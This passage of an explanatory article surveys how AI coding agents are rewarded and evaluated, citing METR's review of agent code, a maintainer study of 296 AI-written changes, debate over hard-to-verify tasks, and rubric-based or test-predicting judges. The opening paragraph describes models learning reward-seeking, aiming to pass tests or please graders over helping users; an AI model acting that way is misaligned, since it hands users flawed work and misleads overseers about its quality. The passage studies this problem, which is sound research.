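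Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow as companies do more reinforcement learning, because predicting what the grader will reward helps in almost every training task. Going back to human labels would not remove the incentive, since a reward model trained on them is also a grader. Code that only looks good is less likely to pass tests than to convince a human rater, but a model can still learn to aim for passing the tests instead of helping the user.

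### What maintainers notice

Maintainers, who decide which changes a software project accepts, look for more than passing tests. METR's *Research Update* (2025) gave an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the original programmers' tests, which it could not see, 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). METR's staff then reviewed its work on 15 of the tasks and judged that none of it was ready to accept.

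Only four of those 15 changes had passed the tests, so the result is weaker evidence about test-passing code than it first seems. All four lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one got the main function wrong in a way the tests had missed. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each of the four, while the original tasks had taken people 1.3 hours on average. The reviewers were not the projects' maintainers, and METR calls its time estimates rough.

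In March 2026, four maintainers from three other open-source projects gave a firmer answer by reviewing 296 changes written by AI agents, most of which had passed the tests for their task. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. For comparison, they also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. Even after an adjustment for this strictness, they would have rejected about half of the AI changes that had passed the tests.

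Some of the rejections were about style or the project's conventions. Others were for faults that the tests had missed and the maintainers found by reading the code: the change broke another part of the program or failed to fix the reported problem. It was rare for a valid change to fail the tests. In a small check of changes that had failed, the maintainers found a valid one for only one of 27 tasks.

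The agents had a single attempt and couldn't revise their work in response to comments, as human contributors can. The best of them date from 2025, and current models may do better. The maintainers were also inconsistent, rejecting about a third of the work that their own projects had once accepted, so a preference label from one maintainer would be quite noisy. But it would contain some information about quality, whereas a test-based reward is the same for any change that passes the tests, whether or not a maintainer would accept it.

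### Tasks without a usable test

For some requests, nobody can write a test in advance. METR gives the example of documentation, whose quality is hard to check automatically because it is prose. It is also hard to check automatically whether a page looks good. A model can write tests for a vague request, but it may build its own misunderstanding into them.

If companies train models mainly on tasks they can test, models should improve fastest on those tasks. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. They cite their own trial of open-ended AI research, in which expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading agents produced.

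Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, replies that being worse at something is different from improving slowly at it. He estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to verify. He argues that tasks vary in how verifiable they are and that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to others, but accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average. The two positions are less opposed than they seem, because the gap between checkable and hard-to-verify tasks can widen even while AI improves quickly at both.

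One substitute for tests is a list of criteria that an AI judge marks as met or not. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) studies rewards of this kind. Each criterion has a weight, which is negative for faults, and the reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the sum of the positive weights. For example, suppose the weights for documentation are 3 for explaining every input, 2 for including an example, and −4 for describing a feature that doesn't exist. A text that does all three scores $(3 + 2 - 4)/5 = 0.2$.

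According to its subtitle, the paper finds training "robust to erroneous rewards", which would let developers use cheaper judges. But it measures a judge's errors against a better judge's verdicts, so it cannot detect mistakes that both make. It also does not examine which errors do the most damage. The experiments with preference labels suggest that the type of error matters, because patterned errors hurt the models in those experiments much more than random ones.

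Another substitute is a judge that predicts test results without running the code. *SWE-Critix* (2026) trains a model to read the record of a coding agent's work and say whether the agent succeeded. The model gets +1 if its verdict matches the real test results and −1 if it doesn't. Such a judge could score work on projects too difficult to set up and run. But even a judge that predicted test results perfectly would inherit the tests' limits, because it would approve every change that passes, including the half that the maintainers would have rejected.
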